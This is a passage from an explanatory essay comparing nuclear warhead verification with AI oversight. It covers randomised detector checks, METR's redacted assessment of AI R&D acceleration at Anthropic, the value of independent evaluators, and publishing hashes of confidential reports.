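Random variation in the counts doesn't reveal the design either. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, as radiation counts usually do, then so does their sum, and its distribution depends only on N. Every genuine design therefore produces the same distribution of readings, so the leakage is zero. If N is 10,000, the total typically varies by about 100, so a fake that lets through 500 fewer neutrons is easy to detect.

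The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. The inspector therefore also measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile, and chooses at random which set of detectors to use on which object. A host that prepared one set for the genuine warhead and another for the fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 0.1% chance of escaping it in all of ten rounds.

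An AI inspection can use this approach when there is a reference to compare against. For example, a verification facility can check whether a recorded answer came from a declared model and return a pass or a fail. A check for misuse has no reference equivalent to the genuine warhead, so the parties would have to agree on a classifier and a threshold, and the result would include all of the classifier's mistakes.

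### An evaluator's verdict without the evidence

Outside evaluators can act as an information barrier by examining confidential material inside a company and publishing a conclusion. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

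A reader who had considered eight rates of progress equally likely, and took METR's answer as certain, would gain only 3 bits from the main conclusion. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to pay closer attention, but the reader cannot repeat the calculation, find a mistake in it or judge how much the answer depends on one piece of evidence. Outsiders do not know how much evidence was redacted, so they cannot calculate what share of the information the public received.

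The verdict is useful only if METR could have reached a different one. METR has shown some willingness to disagree with Anthropic, since it also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. It also disclosed that the redactions covered much of its best evidence, which is a reason to put less weight on the public part of the argument. But readers cannot test METR's judgement about a confidential research programme the way a warhead inspector can test a barrier on known objects.

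A second evaluator with the same access would help. If each had a 10% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong 1% of the time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. They work under agreed scopes, so they may not all examine the same question. Any two that rely on the same faulty company data could also make the same mistake.

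METR could also borrow a step from the fingerprinting proposal and publish a hash of its complete report now. If Anthropic agreed to release the redacted parts once they were no longer useful to competitors, readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the evidence. METR would have to add a long random number to the report before hashing it and keep that number secret until the release. Otherwise, where a redaction hides only a single figure, someone may be able to recover it by checking guesses against the hash.
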